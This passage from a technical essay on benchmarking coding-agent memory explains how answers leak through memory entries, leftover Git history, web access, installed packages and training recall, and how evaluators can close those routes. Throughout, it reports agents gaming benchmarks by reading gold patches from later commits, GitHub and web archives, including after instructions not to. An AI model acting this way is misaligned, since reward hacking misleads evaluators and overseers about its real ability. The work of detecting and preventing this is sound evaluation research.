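MemDev-Bench first screened out backports and near-copies, and human reviewers then removed earlier tasks that directly revealed the solution. Human review can catch an abandoned patch that shares no words or commits with the accepted one, but it takes a lot of work, and it is hard to decide how much an earlier task may reveal. The benchmark keeps earlier pull requests that address "essentially the same problem" if they don't directly reveal the solution. It counts an entry as strongly related if the entry alone tells the agent fairly concretely where to look and what kind of change to make, which can amount to the answer when the fix is only two lines.

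People can apply categories like these consistently. Three further engineers labelled 2,270 of the earlier tasks from scratch, and their agreement on relevance was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But relevance is about how useful an entry is, and reviewers may agree less on whether it reveals the fix.

MemDev-Bench also counts only merged pull requests as related. This keeps unreliable advice out of the related histories, but it means the benchmark can't test what an agent does when the most relevant entry is a rejected attempt, as in the Django case.

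An evaluator can add a comparison of patches. Git's `patch-id` command gives two copies of the same change the same number, even if they are in different commits. For changes that are only similar, one can take the set $G$ of lines that the gold patch adds and the set $E$ of lines that the entry's patch adds, and calculate

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G \cap E|}{|G|}.$$

The comparison has to use the original patch, because a MemGovern card doesn't quote code. The overlap would probably be close to 1 for the Sphinx card and low for the Django card, since the two Django patches took different approaches. A low value therefore doesn't prove that an entry concerns another bug. An unrelated entry could also have a high value, since the Django login fix described at the start, for example, adds two lines that check for missing values, and an unrelated function might well contain the same check.

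I would use the overlap only to decide which entries a person should read first. The person can then judge whether the earlier work was an attempt to solve the test issue, which is usually easier than judging whether an entry is too helpful.

### Reporting both scores

Reasonable evaluators disagree about whether to keep these entries, so a study can report one score with them and one without. If the store is fixed, the evaluator needs to rerun only the tasks that had such entries, because removing them doesn't affect the others. If the agent adds to its memory as it goes, the evaluator has to rerun the whole sequence. As with the date filter, the evaluator should remove the entries before the search.

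Suppose 30 of 500 tasks have an earlier attempt in the memory. The agent solves 18 of these tasks with the earlier attempts available and 12 with them removed, so the overall scores differ by 1.2 points. If the whole gain from memory was 4 points, 2.8 remain without the earlier attempts. The study should also give the number of affected tasks and list the removed entries, so that a reader who disagrees about which entries to remove can recalculate the result.

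## Removing later material from the repository copy and the web

Besides the memory, the agent has its own copy of the repository, usually in a container (an isolated environment with its own files and software), and it may have web access. However strict the memory's cutoff is, the agent can read the gold patch if its copy still includes the commit that fixed the test bug or if it can open the merged pull request on GitHub.

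Comparing the agent's score with a no-memory baseline may not cancel out the leak, even though both have the same access. The leak can make the memory's benefit look smaller or larger than it is. An agent that can look up most of the answers has little left to gain from a memory, so the leak can hide a real benefit. But a memory may also make the agent more likely to look through the project's history, or give it a file name or issue number to search for. The agent would then find the fix more often than the baseline does, which would inflate the memory's measured benefit.

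### How later commits stay in an old copy

When someone downloads a project and switches to the base commit, Git restores the visible files to their old state. The later commits, up to the day of the download, remain in a hidden folder, and other branches and tags (names that point to particular commits, such as releases) still lead to them.

The maintainers of SWE-bench had written code to remove this later history, but in September 2025 an issue in the benchmark's tracker showed that later commits were still in the test containers and that some agents had read them. On one pytest task, the agent found that later versions had fixed the bug and set out to apply the same fix. The maintainers called the leak a bug and released corrected containers. They also said that it had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, and seemingly only recent models. They may be right, but they relied on a quick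 preliminary search, and nobody had an automatic way to check the older runs.

A correction like this doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers found the same fault and switched to the newest containers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, still had containers downloaded before the correction when it audited its tests in 2026. A study should therefore give the container version as well as the benchmark's name.

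*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, lists SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench as other benchmarks with the same problem. SWE-PolyBench's published containers were free of the leak, but anyone who built new ones from its code would have reintroduced it. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built SWE-bench Multilingual's containers removed later history only from Python projects. For other languages, it removed the link to the original repository, which deletes nothing already in the copy.

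These faults were still present in May 2026, when Poolside, the company where Adams and colleagues work, tested its own coding models on four agent benchmarks. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the official versions of all four gave agents some way to look up solutions, either in leftover repository history or on the web.

### What the leaks were worth

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of later commits by comparing agents' SWE-bench Pro scores in the public containers with their scores in containers that have identical files but no later commits. Without those commits, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.66 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32 points.

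GPT-5.4 opened the commit with the gold patch on 5.33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 4.67%, yet GPT-5.4's score fell less. Perhaps GPT-5.4 would have solved more of those tasks anyway. The drop for Opus 4.6 is also larger than the share of tasks on which it opened that commit, so part of the drop must have another cause, such as chance or reading the fix by another route.

When the researchers also told two other models to inspect the Git history, leftover commits raised the score of Qwen3.6 27B by 17.13% and that of Qwen3-Coder Next by 21.12%. This is a concern for tests of systems that remember project history, because such systems usually come with instructions to consult past commits. If only the agent with the memory gets those instructions, a leak in the repository copy could be mistaken for a very large gain from memory.

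*Claw-SWE-Bench* ran eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later commits. No model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

The effect also depends on how developers trained the model, so a leak that didn't help one model may still help another. Many coding models learn by reinforcement learning, in which they get a reward when their patch passes the tests. If the training containers include the fixes, a model can earn the reward by looking them up. At Poolside, one model's score jumped by 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64% on SWE-bench Pro, and the team traced the jump to leftover history. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports the opposite. Its developers had blocked such lookups throughout training, and when they lifted the restriction for a test, the score fell slightly. They suspect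 that the model had never learned to exploit the history well. Some developers now clean the training data too, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

#### Adding the web

Some agents find the fix online more often than in the repository. Cursor used a language model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online in 57% of runs, and found the fix in commits left in the repository in 9%. Among the successful runs, 63% retrieved the fix. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

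If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, about 55% of all runs passed after the agent had retrieved the fix. The score fell by only 14.1 points, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without help. The share of runs in which an agent retrieved the fix therefore overstates how much retrieval raised the score.

Cursor has an interest in the comparison because it sells Composer 2.5, but that model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a more obvious interest in persuading readers that public benchmarks are unreliable, since Jain recommends tests built from private code and gives Cursor's own benchmark as the example.

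Private code doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a test that the company Superconductor built from ten pull requests in its own code. In 49 of 339 runs, the agent retrieved the real solution from the Git history or from GitHub, and in 32 of those it reused the solution directly. (Superconductor sells benchmarks of this kind, so it too has something to gain from showing that it can fix the leak.)

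*MemDev-Bench* reports the most relevant figures for research on memory. With open web access and no memory, the agent resolved 93.31% of 344 tasks. It resolved 73.16% under rules that blocked the Git history, other copies of the project, and the web as sources of answers. The difference of about 20 points is roughly nine to twenty times the average gain from memory implied by the benchmark's results. Open access would also have left only 23 unsolved tasks on which a memory could help, compared with about 92 under the stricter rules.

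| Study | Benchmark | What the researchers closed off | Drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | SWE-bench Pro | later commits | Opus 4.6: 6.9; Sonnet 4.6: 3.7; GPT-5.4: 3.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | later commits | Opus 4.7: 8.0; Kimi 2.6: 5.0; Qwen 3.6-flash: 2.0 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | all history and most of the web | Composer 2.5: 20.7; Opus 4.8 Max: 14.1; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
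| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | all history and most of the web | Opus 4.8 Max: 9.1; Composer 2.5: 7.5; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
| *MemDev-Bench* | 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | all history and web sources of answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 20.2 |

Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 6.9 points when one team removed only the later commits, but by less than one point under Cursor's stricter setup, which removed all history and most of the web. The teams used different agent programs and prompts, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. I wouldn't use any of these figures to correct another study's score.

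Leaks can also change rankings. Among the 18 configurations that Cursor lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 falls from 9th place to last under the stricter rules, while Opus 4.6 Max rises from 15th to 8th with almost the same score.

#### Drops that come from lost tools

Some of these drops may be unrelated to leaked answers, because an agent without the web also loses documentation and discussions of similar errors that a deployed agent could have used. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which also bars web access, notes that some issue texts contain links or images that the agent then can't open. Cursor's stricter setup removes all earlier commits as well as the later ones, and *MemDev-Bench* doesn't let the agent read either.

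This objection applies much less to the experiments that removed only later commits, because the agent kept its files and earlier history. They show that later commits left in the repository can by themselves raise scores by several points. The larger drops reflect the loss of both leaked answers and other useful material, and the published totals don't separate the two. Separating them cleanly for the web would require a copy of the web as it stood at the cutoff.

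### Cleaning the repository copy

An evaluator can close these routes in the following order:

1. Start at the base commit and keep only the history that leads up to it.
2. Discard everything else in the copy.
3. Check that no later object survives.
4. Allow network access only for the packages and services that the task needs.
5. Use software built before the fix.

The first step uses the order of commits, not their dates, for the reasons given earlier.

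Deleting branches is not enough for the second step, because Git stores commits, folder listings and file contents as separate objects and keeps each one for some time after the last name pointing to it is gone. Superconductor's cleanup therefore removes every other branch and tag, the links to outside repositories, Git's temporary pointers and its log of earlier positions, then deletes all objects that cannot be reached from the base commit. Another way is to create an empty repository and copy only the base commit and its ancestors into it. I think this is safer, because nobody has to remember every place where a later commit might remain.

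For the third step, the evaluator can list every object in the finished copy and confirm that each one belongs to the permitted history. A quicker test is to request the commit that contains the gold patch and confirm that the request fails. The evaluator should run both checks on the container that the agent will receive, not just inspect the code that builds it. The SWE-bench maintainers believed their code was sufficient, but checking the finished containers would have shown that it wasn't.

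Superconductor reran the tests after its cleanup and found no later commits in the agents' logs. The agent that had ranked first fell to eighth.

#### When the memory ends before the code does

If the memory's cutoff is earlier than the base commit, a repository copy that keeps all history up to the base commit contains material from after the cutoff. In the earlier example, the memory ends when the user files the issue on 1 March, but the base commit dates from 18 March. The agent can read the messages and patches of commits from the 17 days in between, and one of those commits might be a preparatory change for the fix.

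Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a stricter rule that removes all Git history after the original issue. An evaluator can follow this rule and still give the agent the later code by keeping the real history up to 1 March and adding one artificial commit that brings the files to their state on 18 March. The agent can still compare the two states, but it can't see who made each change or why. If the evaluator keeps the ordinary history instead, the no-memory baseline should have it too.

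#### Tools that go around the filter

The memory's own tools also need to be restricted to earlier material. If RepoMem's commit viewer, for example, read from a complete copy of the repository, it could open a later commit that the commit search would not return. Both tools should read from the cleaned history. If the evaluator stores the unfiltered memory as a file in the agent's container, the agent may be able to read it without using the search. The memory should be kept outside the container, behind a service that filters every request.

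### One commit or the real history

An evaluator can delete the history instead of cleaning it. Cursor's stricter setup replaces the history with a single commit containing the files at the start of the task, and restores the original history only for scoring. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same setup for a benchmark of security bugs. This setup is easy to build and to check, since the agent's copy should have only one commit.

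But it also removes material that a deployed agent would have had. The security benchmark's developers tried a version with the full history on a bug in bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug was a regression, meaning something that had worked before had broken again. The agent looked for the original fix, followed it almost line for line and described it as "the fix pattern used before". The developers treat this as leakage. If the fix was older than the cutoff, as the agent's description suggests, I would count this as a legitimate and quite good use of history.

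Deleting the history can also make a memory system look more valuable than it is. If the agent with the memory can search thousands of old commits while the baseline has a single-commit repository, the comparison measures the value of having any history at all. A team deciding whether to install a memory system already has the Git history and wants to know what the system adds to it. The difference can be large, since MemCoder got more than half of its gain from raw commits alone.

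The SWE-Time benchmark (Xiao et al., November 2026) keeps the original repository history for tasks in which the agent must find the commit that broke something. The agent can read, compare and test old versions up to the cutoff. Commits also keep their original identifiers. Entries in an agent's memory may refer to commits by identifier, and rebuilding the history with new identifiers would break those references.

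Before accepting a task, Xiao and colleagues check that the first commit after the cutoff on the main line of development is unreachable, look for stray branches and tags, and compare the visible files with a recorded fingerprint. They prepare tasks from the same repository one at a time so that material from one can't end up in another. These checks take more work than creating a single commit, but a program can do most of the work.

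On 300 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right commit 62.0% of the time with the full history, but only 28.0% of the time when the old code was removed, leaving the messages, authors, dates and order of the commits. An agent that fixes bugs would probably lose much less, since its task isn't about the history itself. Still, an agent that is meant to learn from history needs the real history up to the cutoff, and so does its baseline. A single-commit copy is reasonable when the study concerns only the agent's own past attempts, as long as the report says so.

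Removing the later history is better than forbidding the agent to read the history at all. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* bars two common Git commands and, where it can't disable them, counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used either. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 runs used Git but only 49 retrieved the solution, so a rule like this would penalize many agents for ordinary work.

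### Limiting the network

The simplest rule is to block all network access, as Epoch AI does. The evaluator installs everything the project needs in advance and then disconnects the container. This doesn't work for tasks whose tests contact an outside service. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems, and one of the typical reasons is that they need network access.

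If the agent has to install packages during the task, the evaluator can block network access to everything except a short list of addresses. Cursor permits only package registries, the public sites from which developers install software. *MemDev-Bench* leaves the network open for ordinary work but turns off the agent's web search, tells it not to look for answers, and checks each command for forbidden sites such as GitHub. This preserves more of the agent's normal tools, but the list of forbidden sites has to include every place where the answer might be. In Cursor's audit, one agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the gold patch. After Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents turned to web archives.

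Access to package registries also needs to be limited, because an agent that can install dependencies from a registry can also download a later release of the project under test, with the corrected code. *MemDev-Bench* bars other copies of the project but lets the agent install and inspect separate packages. An evaluator could go further and run a local registry that contains only the required packages, in versions released before the cutoff. This would also exclude later versions of dependencies that include a similar fix.

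Poolside found it hard to block GitHub completely because its setup and scoring programs downloaded dependencies from there. An evaluator can give those programs access before the agent starts and after it finishes, but not while it is working. Some connections have to stay open during the task, such as those to the language model and to a memory service on another computer. A web search that runs on the model provider's servers may bypass the container's network, so the evaluator has to switch it off separately.

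An instruction not to look up the answer is worth including, but it can't replace these limits. When Adams and colleagues added one to the prompt for a model that was especially prone to such lookups, the model looked up answers less often but didn't stop. The instruction also makes clear what the test forbids, so an evaluator can fairly reject a run that ignores it. Some agents still look for later material after it has been removed, so it's worth reading a sample of the logs.

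### Software built after the fix

A container can have a clean repository history and no network access and still include the fix in its installed software. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a program for processing data. The task's container had a copy of jq built after the developers fixed the bug. When the agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, jq worked correctly. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed and started looking for the fix.

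Here the installed program showed only that a fix existed. In languages such as Python, an installed package usually includes its source code, so a later version of the project could show the agent the corrected lines. A later version can also mislead an agent that isn't looking for the fix, because the agent may test the installed copy by mistake and conclude that there is nothing to fix.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by building the project from the base commit and removing any other copies, including those in package caches. The evaluator can also run the issue's example in the finished container before the agent starts. If the bug doesn't appear, the container may be running later code.

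## Allowing for fixes the model learned in training

Even if an evaluator filters the memory, cleans the repository copy and blocks the web, the model may have learned the fix in training. Developers train language models on public code, and a recent copy of Django contains most of the fixes the project has merged over the years. Researchers call this training-data contamination. A cutoff on retrieval can't prevent it, because the agent can produce the fix without retrieving anything.

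OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a Django fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 was given a task's ID and part of the issue's title, and it produced the two-line login fix described at the start, although a good programmer could guess most of that fix from the title.

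A model may also have learned later facts about a project in training. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue never mentions. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from its training, that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Someone working only from the issue would probably have failed those tests.

### Asking the model which files changed

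One test for recall is to show a model an issue without any code and ask which file the fix changed. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) ran this test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a changed file for 60% to 76% of tasks. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, none scored above 53%.

Some of this gap may come from familiarity with a project. A model that knows where Django keeps its login code can also find the right file for a new bug, and a deployed agent may use that knowledge. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested models on 217 mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, where scores ranged from 50% to 68%. The fall in the best score from 76% to 68% is better evidence that models remember particular fixes, because the projects are the same. The pattern also held when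 the researchers left out issues that mention file paths or import statements.

In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answers also occurred in the real code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Familiarity with the projects should have helped with both, so the gap looks more like memory of specific code.

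Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar comparison on Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. They used 500 issues from BeetleBox (a set of bugs from other projects) and two monthly batches from SWE-rebench (a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks). The table shows the results for Claude 3.5, and those for Claude 3.7 are similar.

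| Model sees | Model must name | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| issue | all changed files | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| issue | at least one | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| issue and file list | all changed files | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% | 28.0% |
| issue and file list | at least one | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

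The most striking gap, in the first row, partly reflects the size of the fixes. On BeetleBox, the model often found one changed file without finding them all, which suggests that the fixes there change more files. In the last row, the model did better on the January batch than on SWE-bench Verified, although Prathifkumar and colleagues write that the Verified results are always better. Since a list of files closes much of the gap, much of what the model remembered was probably the layout of these projects, not the fixes.

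Sehgal and colleagues found that the model behind INQUEST recalled almost no fixes. They gave it 1,000 issue keys, such as KAFKA-6624, and asked which files each fix had changed. The model reported remembering none of them and scored 0.0%. When they added the issue's title, it reported remembering 2.1% of the fixes and included a changed file among its first five answers for 1.6% of the issues.

Several things could explain the difference. INQUEST uses a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers also asked the model what it remembered, so it could decline to answer, whereas Liang and colleagues asked for a file in every case and so counted good guesses. An issue key is also a much weaker cue than the full text of an issue. As Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can't recite a fix may still recognize the right file when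 it sees the report and the code.

### Looking for recall in the scores

Naming a file is only part of fixing a bug, so some researchers have tried to measure how recall affects the resolve rate. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise the project with a tool that renames files, classes and functions, reorders definitions, rewrites code near the bug and rewords the issue, without changing how the program behaves. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate from 46.8% to 35.6%, and those of the other three models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue had little or none.

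The new names, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, could simply make the code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% with either set of names. This result is encouraging, but it represents only 19 solved tasks in each case. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the new names. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which random variation could easily offset. An evaluator who uses this method to test a memory also has to rename everything in its entries, or the entries will reveal the original names.

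*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model could have seen the fix. It first tests whether the model can complete rare snippets that recur in the project's code, then checks whether the fix was still in that code when the model's training data ended. It doesn't compare the model's patch with the gold patch, because a model can produce the same fix without having seen it, or write a memorized fix differently.

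They used this to remove exposed tasks from published SWE-bench Verified results. Resolve rates fell by a relative 42.5% for 2023 models, but by only 5.2% for 2025 models. But on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, each of the ten best submissions lost more than 20%. The remaining tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to recall, since they include many whose fixes the project later removed or rewrote.

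#### Why splitting tasks by date often shows nothing

If recall raises scores, a model should do worse on tasks from after its training data ends. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026; not the Sehgal behind INQUEST) looked for this drop in a benchmark where agents make scientific software run faster, and found no consistent drop across three models. Claude Sonnet 4 made programs about 9% faster both on tasks from more than six months before its training data ended and on tasks from the first three months after.

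The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It divided 108 tasks into six periods, an average of at most 18 per period, and GPT-5's speedup fell from 17% in the oldest period to 5% in the newest. Recall may also matter less for this kind of task than for one whose hidden tests require a specific name, such as `edit_only`, because an agent can speed up a program in many ways without remembering the developers' solution.

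Other date splits have favoured the newer tasks. *EvoOtter* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on 48.1% of the tasks from before the model's training data ended and 54.6% of those from after. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports equal or better results on newer compiler bugs, but notes that fewer of them may have been hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that older and newer benchmarks contain different tasks, so the difference in scores doesn't measure recall alone.

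These findings are compatible if models mostly remember fixes that appear in many places online. SWE-bench Verified is a clear example, because people have copied and discussed its tasks for years. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of recall on the newer SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Whether the no-memory baseline cancels recall

As with leaks in the repository copy, comparing against a no-memory baseline removes the effect of recall only if recall adds the same number of solved tasks to both runs. The model may instead recall fixes for tasks that the memory would otherwise have helped it solve, or an entry in the memory may prompt it to recall a fix that it wouldn't have recalled from the issue alone.

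Let $r$ be the share of tasks that the model solves from recall in both runs, $g$ the gain that the memory brings on the other tasks by ordinary means, and $s$ the share of all tasks that the agent solves only because an entry prompted recall. The measured gain is then

$$(1-r)\,g + s.$$

Suppose the memory would add 5 points by ordinary means, and the model already recalls the fixes for 20% of the tasks. The measured gain falls to 4 points. If entries also prompt recall on another 2% of tasks, the measured gain rises to 6 points. Without knowing $r$ and $s$, the evaluator can't tell whether the published gain is too high or too low.

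The strongest models already solve so much of SWE-bench Verified that a memory can barely raise their scores. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, which leaves 25 of the 500 tasks unsolved. OpenAI's reviewers had found about 82 tasks with faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If both figures are right, the model solved at least 57 of those. The reviewers may have been too strict, but the model recalling fixes it learned in training would also explain the result.

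Prompted recall is harder to assess because none of the tests above included a memory, but they do show that small hints can be enough to trigger it. In a preliminary experiment for *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether it produced details of the fix that it hadn't been given. It did so for more than 65% of the tasks, including parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%. Some of these details may have been good guesses. Still, even an admissible memory entry could provide further hints, because an old fix to the same file contains function names and other details.

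An evaluator can check whether retrieved entries prompted the model to recall fixes from training, using the tasks that the agent solved only with the memory. The model describes each fix twice without seeing the code, once from the issue alone and once from the issue and the retrieved entry. If only the second description includes details of the gold patch that appear in neither the issue nor the entry, the entry may have prompted recall. Repeating the check on tasks created after the model's release shows how often a good guess produces the same result.

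### Using tasks newer than the model

The most reliable protection is to use tasks whose fixes didn't exist during the model's training. SWE-bench-Live, on which RepoMem gained about four tasks, and SWE-rebench both supply such tasks. They collect new issues and fixes from GitHub and build a working test environment for each.

Neither SWE-bench-Live nor SWE-rebench is automatically new enough for the models of late 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the training data of Anthropic's current models and the pretraining data of Grok 4.7 extend to June 2026. SWE-bench-Live (2025) was meant to be updated monthly, but the leaderboard for its smaller Lite set covers only January 2024 to April 2025. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes 860 tasks in monthly batches. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, a 2026 update added 110 tasks from March, April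 and part of May. A model with training data up to June could have seen all of these tasks. An evaluator testing such a model in December needs tasks from July onwards, and may have to collect them.

A developer's stated training cutoff can also be incomplete or missing. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data ends in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. If a model has fixed, downloadable weights, the evaluator can use its release date instead, since the weights can't contain anything written later. This excludes a few months of usable tasks but doesn't rely on the developer's account.

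New tasks can also soon end up in training data. The collection process behind *SWE-rebench* (2025) supplies more than 21,000 tasks for training agents, as well as tasks for testing them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers. It also found signs of recall in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which listed four vocal ranges that a music task's hidden test checks but its instructions don't mention. An evaluator therefore has to compare the dates again for each new model.

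#### What a few months of tasks can show

At the pace of SWE-rebench's spring batch, the five months from July to November would yield roughly 220 tasks. If a memory turned 7% of them from failures into successes and 3% from successes into failures, the gain would be 4 percentage points. With one run per task, the 95% interval for that gain would extend from about 0 to 8 points, so the evaluator would learn little more than that the memory probably helps.

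An older model gives the evaluator more tasks that postdate its training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has a stated training cutoff of June 2024, so all the SWE-rebench batches from 2025 and 2026 are later. If a model's training data is open, as with Olmo 3, the evaluator can search it for the gold patch. But a memory may help an older, weaker model in ways that don't carry over to current models.

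If a study also uses older tasks, it should report the gain from memory separately for tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff. Comparing gains is better than comparing resolve rates because a change in task difficulty affects both the baseline and the run with memory. A much larger gain on the older tasks would be a reason to check whether the memory prompts the model to recall fixes it learned in training.

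A smaller gain on the older tasks is harder to interpret. The model may have recalled the fixes, or it may have learned enough of the project's earlier history in training that the memory added little. A deployed agent also has that earlier knowledge, so it needs a memory mainly for what has happened since training. Tasks from the first few months after training may therefore understate how much a memory would help a year later, so a study should report the time between the end of the training data and each group of tasks.

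## Measuring how much leakage raised a score

A published study that reports a gain from memory may have taken only some of the precautions described so far. To measure how much of the gain came from leakage, an evaluator can run the same agent with and without the filter and compare the scores.

### The experiment

The agent, model and tasks stay the same in every run, and only the memory changes. The table shows four versions of the memory for a task with 6,000 entries from before the cutoff and 4,000 from after it.

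| Version | Earlier entries | Later entries |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered memory | 6,000 | 0 |
| Unfiltered memory | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Size control | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The score with unfiltered memory minus the score with filtered memory estimates how much the later entries raised the score. The filtered-memory score minus the score without memory estimates the gain a deployed agent could expect.

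The filter also makes the memory smaller, which can lower the score even if none of the removed entries leaked anything. When Chen and colleagues tested SWE-Exp on 75 tasks with a growing store of lessons, the resolve rate rose until the store held about 300 lessons and then levelled off. The size control measures this effect by removing as many random earlier entries as the filter removes later ones. If removing 4,000 earlier entries lowers the score by 0.5 points and removing 4,000 later ones lowers it by 3, size explains little of the 3-point drop. The evaluator should draw a new random selection for each run so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw. For the oldest tasks, the later entries outnumber the earlier ones, so the evaluator has to leave those tasks out of this comparison.

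Later entries can also help without containing the answer. For example, the agent may learn something useful about the project from a fix to a different bug, written a year after the test issue. This is still leakage, but to measure how much the answer itself raised the score, an evaluator can add a fifth version that removes only the entries about the test bug.

If the agent builds its memory in chronological order, the evaluator can rerun earlier tasks using the final memory as the unfiltered version. Before rerunning each task, the evaluator should delete the agent's previous attempt at it from the memory, unless they also want to measure that attempt's effect.

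#### Keeping everything else the same

Changing only the memory is hard. MemGovern's prompt, for example, suggests searching the cards after reproducing the bug and before editing the code. An agent might do better just because of the reminder to reproduce the bug, so the version without memory should get the same reminder.

In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) describe several such mistakes in their own tests of a question-answering system. In one comparison, they had corrected the program that reads the model's answers for only one of the two versions, which made memory look 37 points better. With the same correction in both, the difference was 1 point. In another, a server outage caused 17 failures without memory and one with it. Memory scored 7.1 points higher when the failures counted as wrong answers, but 0.6 points lower when they were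 left out. They recommend checking that the requests the two versions send differ in exactly one setting, and alternating which version runs first.

The computer can also affect the results. When Sehgal and colleagues ran INQUEST twice on 20 bug reports, it ranked the same file first both times for 18 of them if both runs used the same machine, but for only 14 or 15 if the runs used two machines with identical software. An evaluator should therefore spread the runs for each version of the memory across the same machines.

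#### The missing evidence

I have found no study that runs this comparison on a coding agent's memory. Sehgal and colleagues count the votes that their date rule removes but don't report the accuracy without the rule. The missing comparison is the most important gap in the evidence, because without it nobody can tell whether leakage typically accounts for half a point of a published gain or most of it.

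Running all five versions four times on 500 tasks would cost about $50 in model calls, assuming each attempt at a task costs about half a cent, as it did with MemGovern in *Delivered, Not Used*.

The closest measurement I know of comes from Son and colleagues. Their system stores its reasoning on each question and retrieves it when a similar question comes up. They had run the same questions many times without emptying the store, so the system could retrieve its own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored entry. On one dataset, the score rose from run to run in all six groups of repeated runs. When they began emptying the store between runs, one dataset's score fell from 0.295 to 0.228. The stored answers were the system's own and could be wrong, so a store of developers' actual fixes might leak more. But answering questions is quite different from repairing programs,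 so I wouldn't assume the drop would be the same size for coding agents.

### How large a leak has to be to show up

Two runs of the same agent rarely solve exactly the same tasks. *Delivered, Not Used* has good data on this because its agent attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times without memory and four times with each of four memory setups. The setups were MemGovern's fixed collection of cards; two configurations of Mem0, which extracts notes from the agent's conversations; and TencentDB Agent Memory, which turns earlier work into reusable instructions. Mem0 and TencentDB started empty, and each project's tasks ran in chronological order.

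| Memory | Resolve rate | Difference from no memory (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | | |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | +0.40 | -0.70 to +1.50 |
| Mem0, local notes only | 72.8% | -0.20 | -1.50 to +1.05 |
| Mem0, local and shared notes | 72.7% | -0.25 | -1.55 to +1.00 |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | -0.30 | -1.50 to +0.85 |

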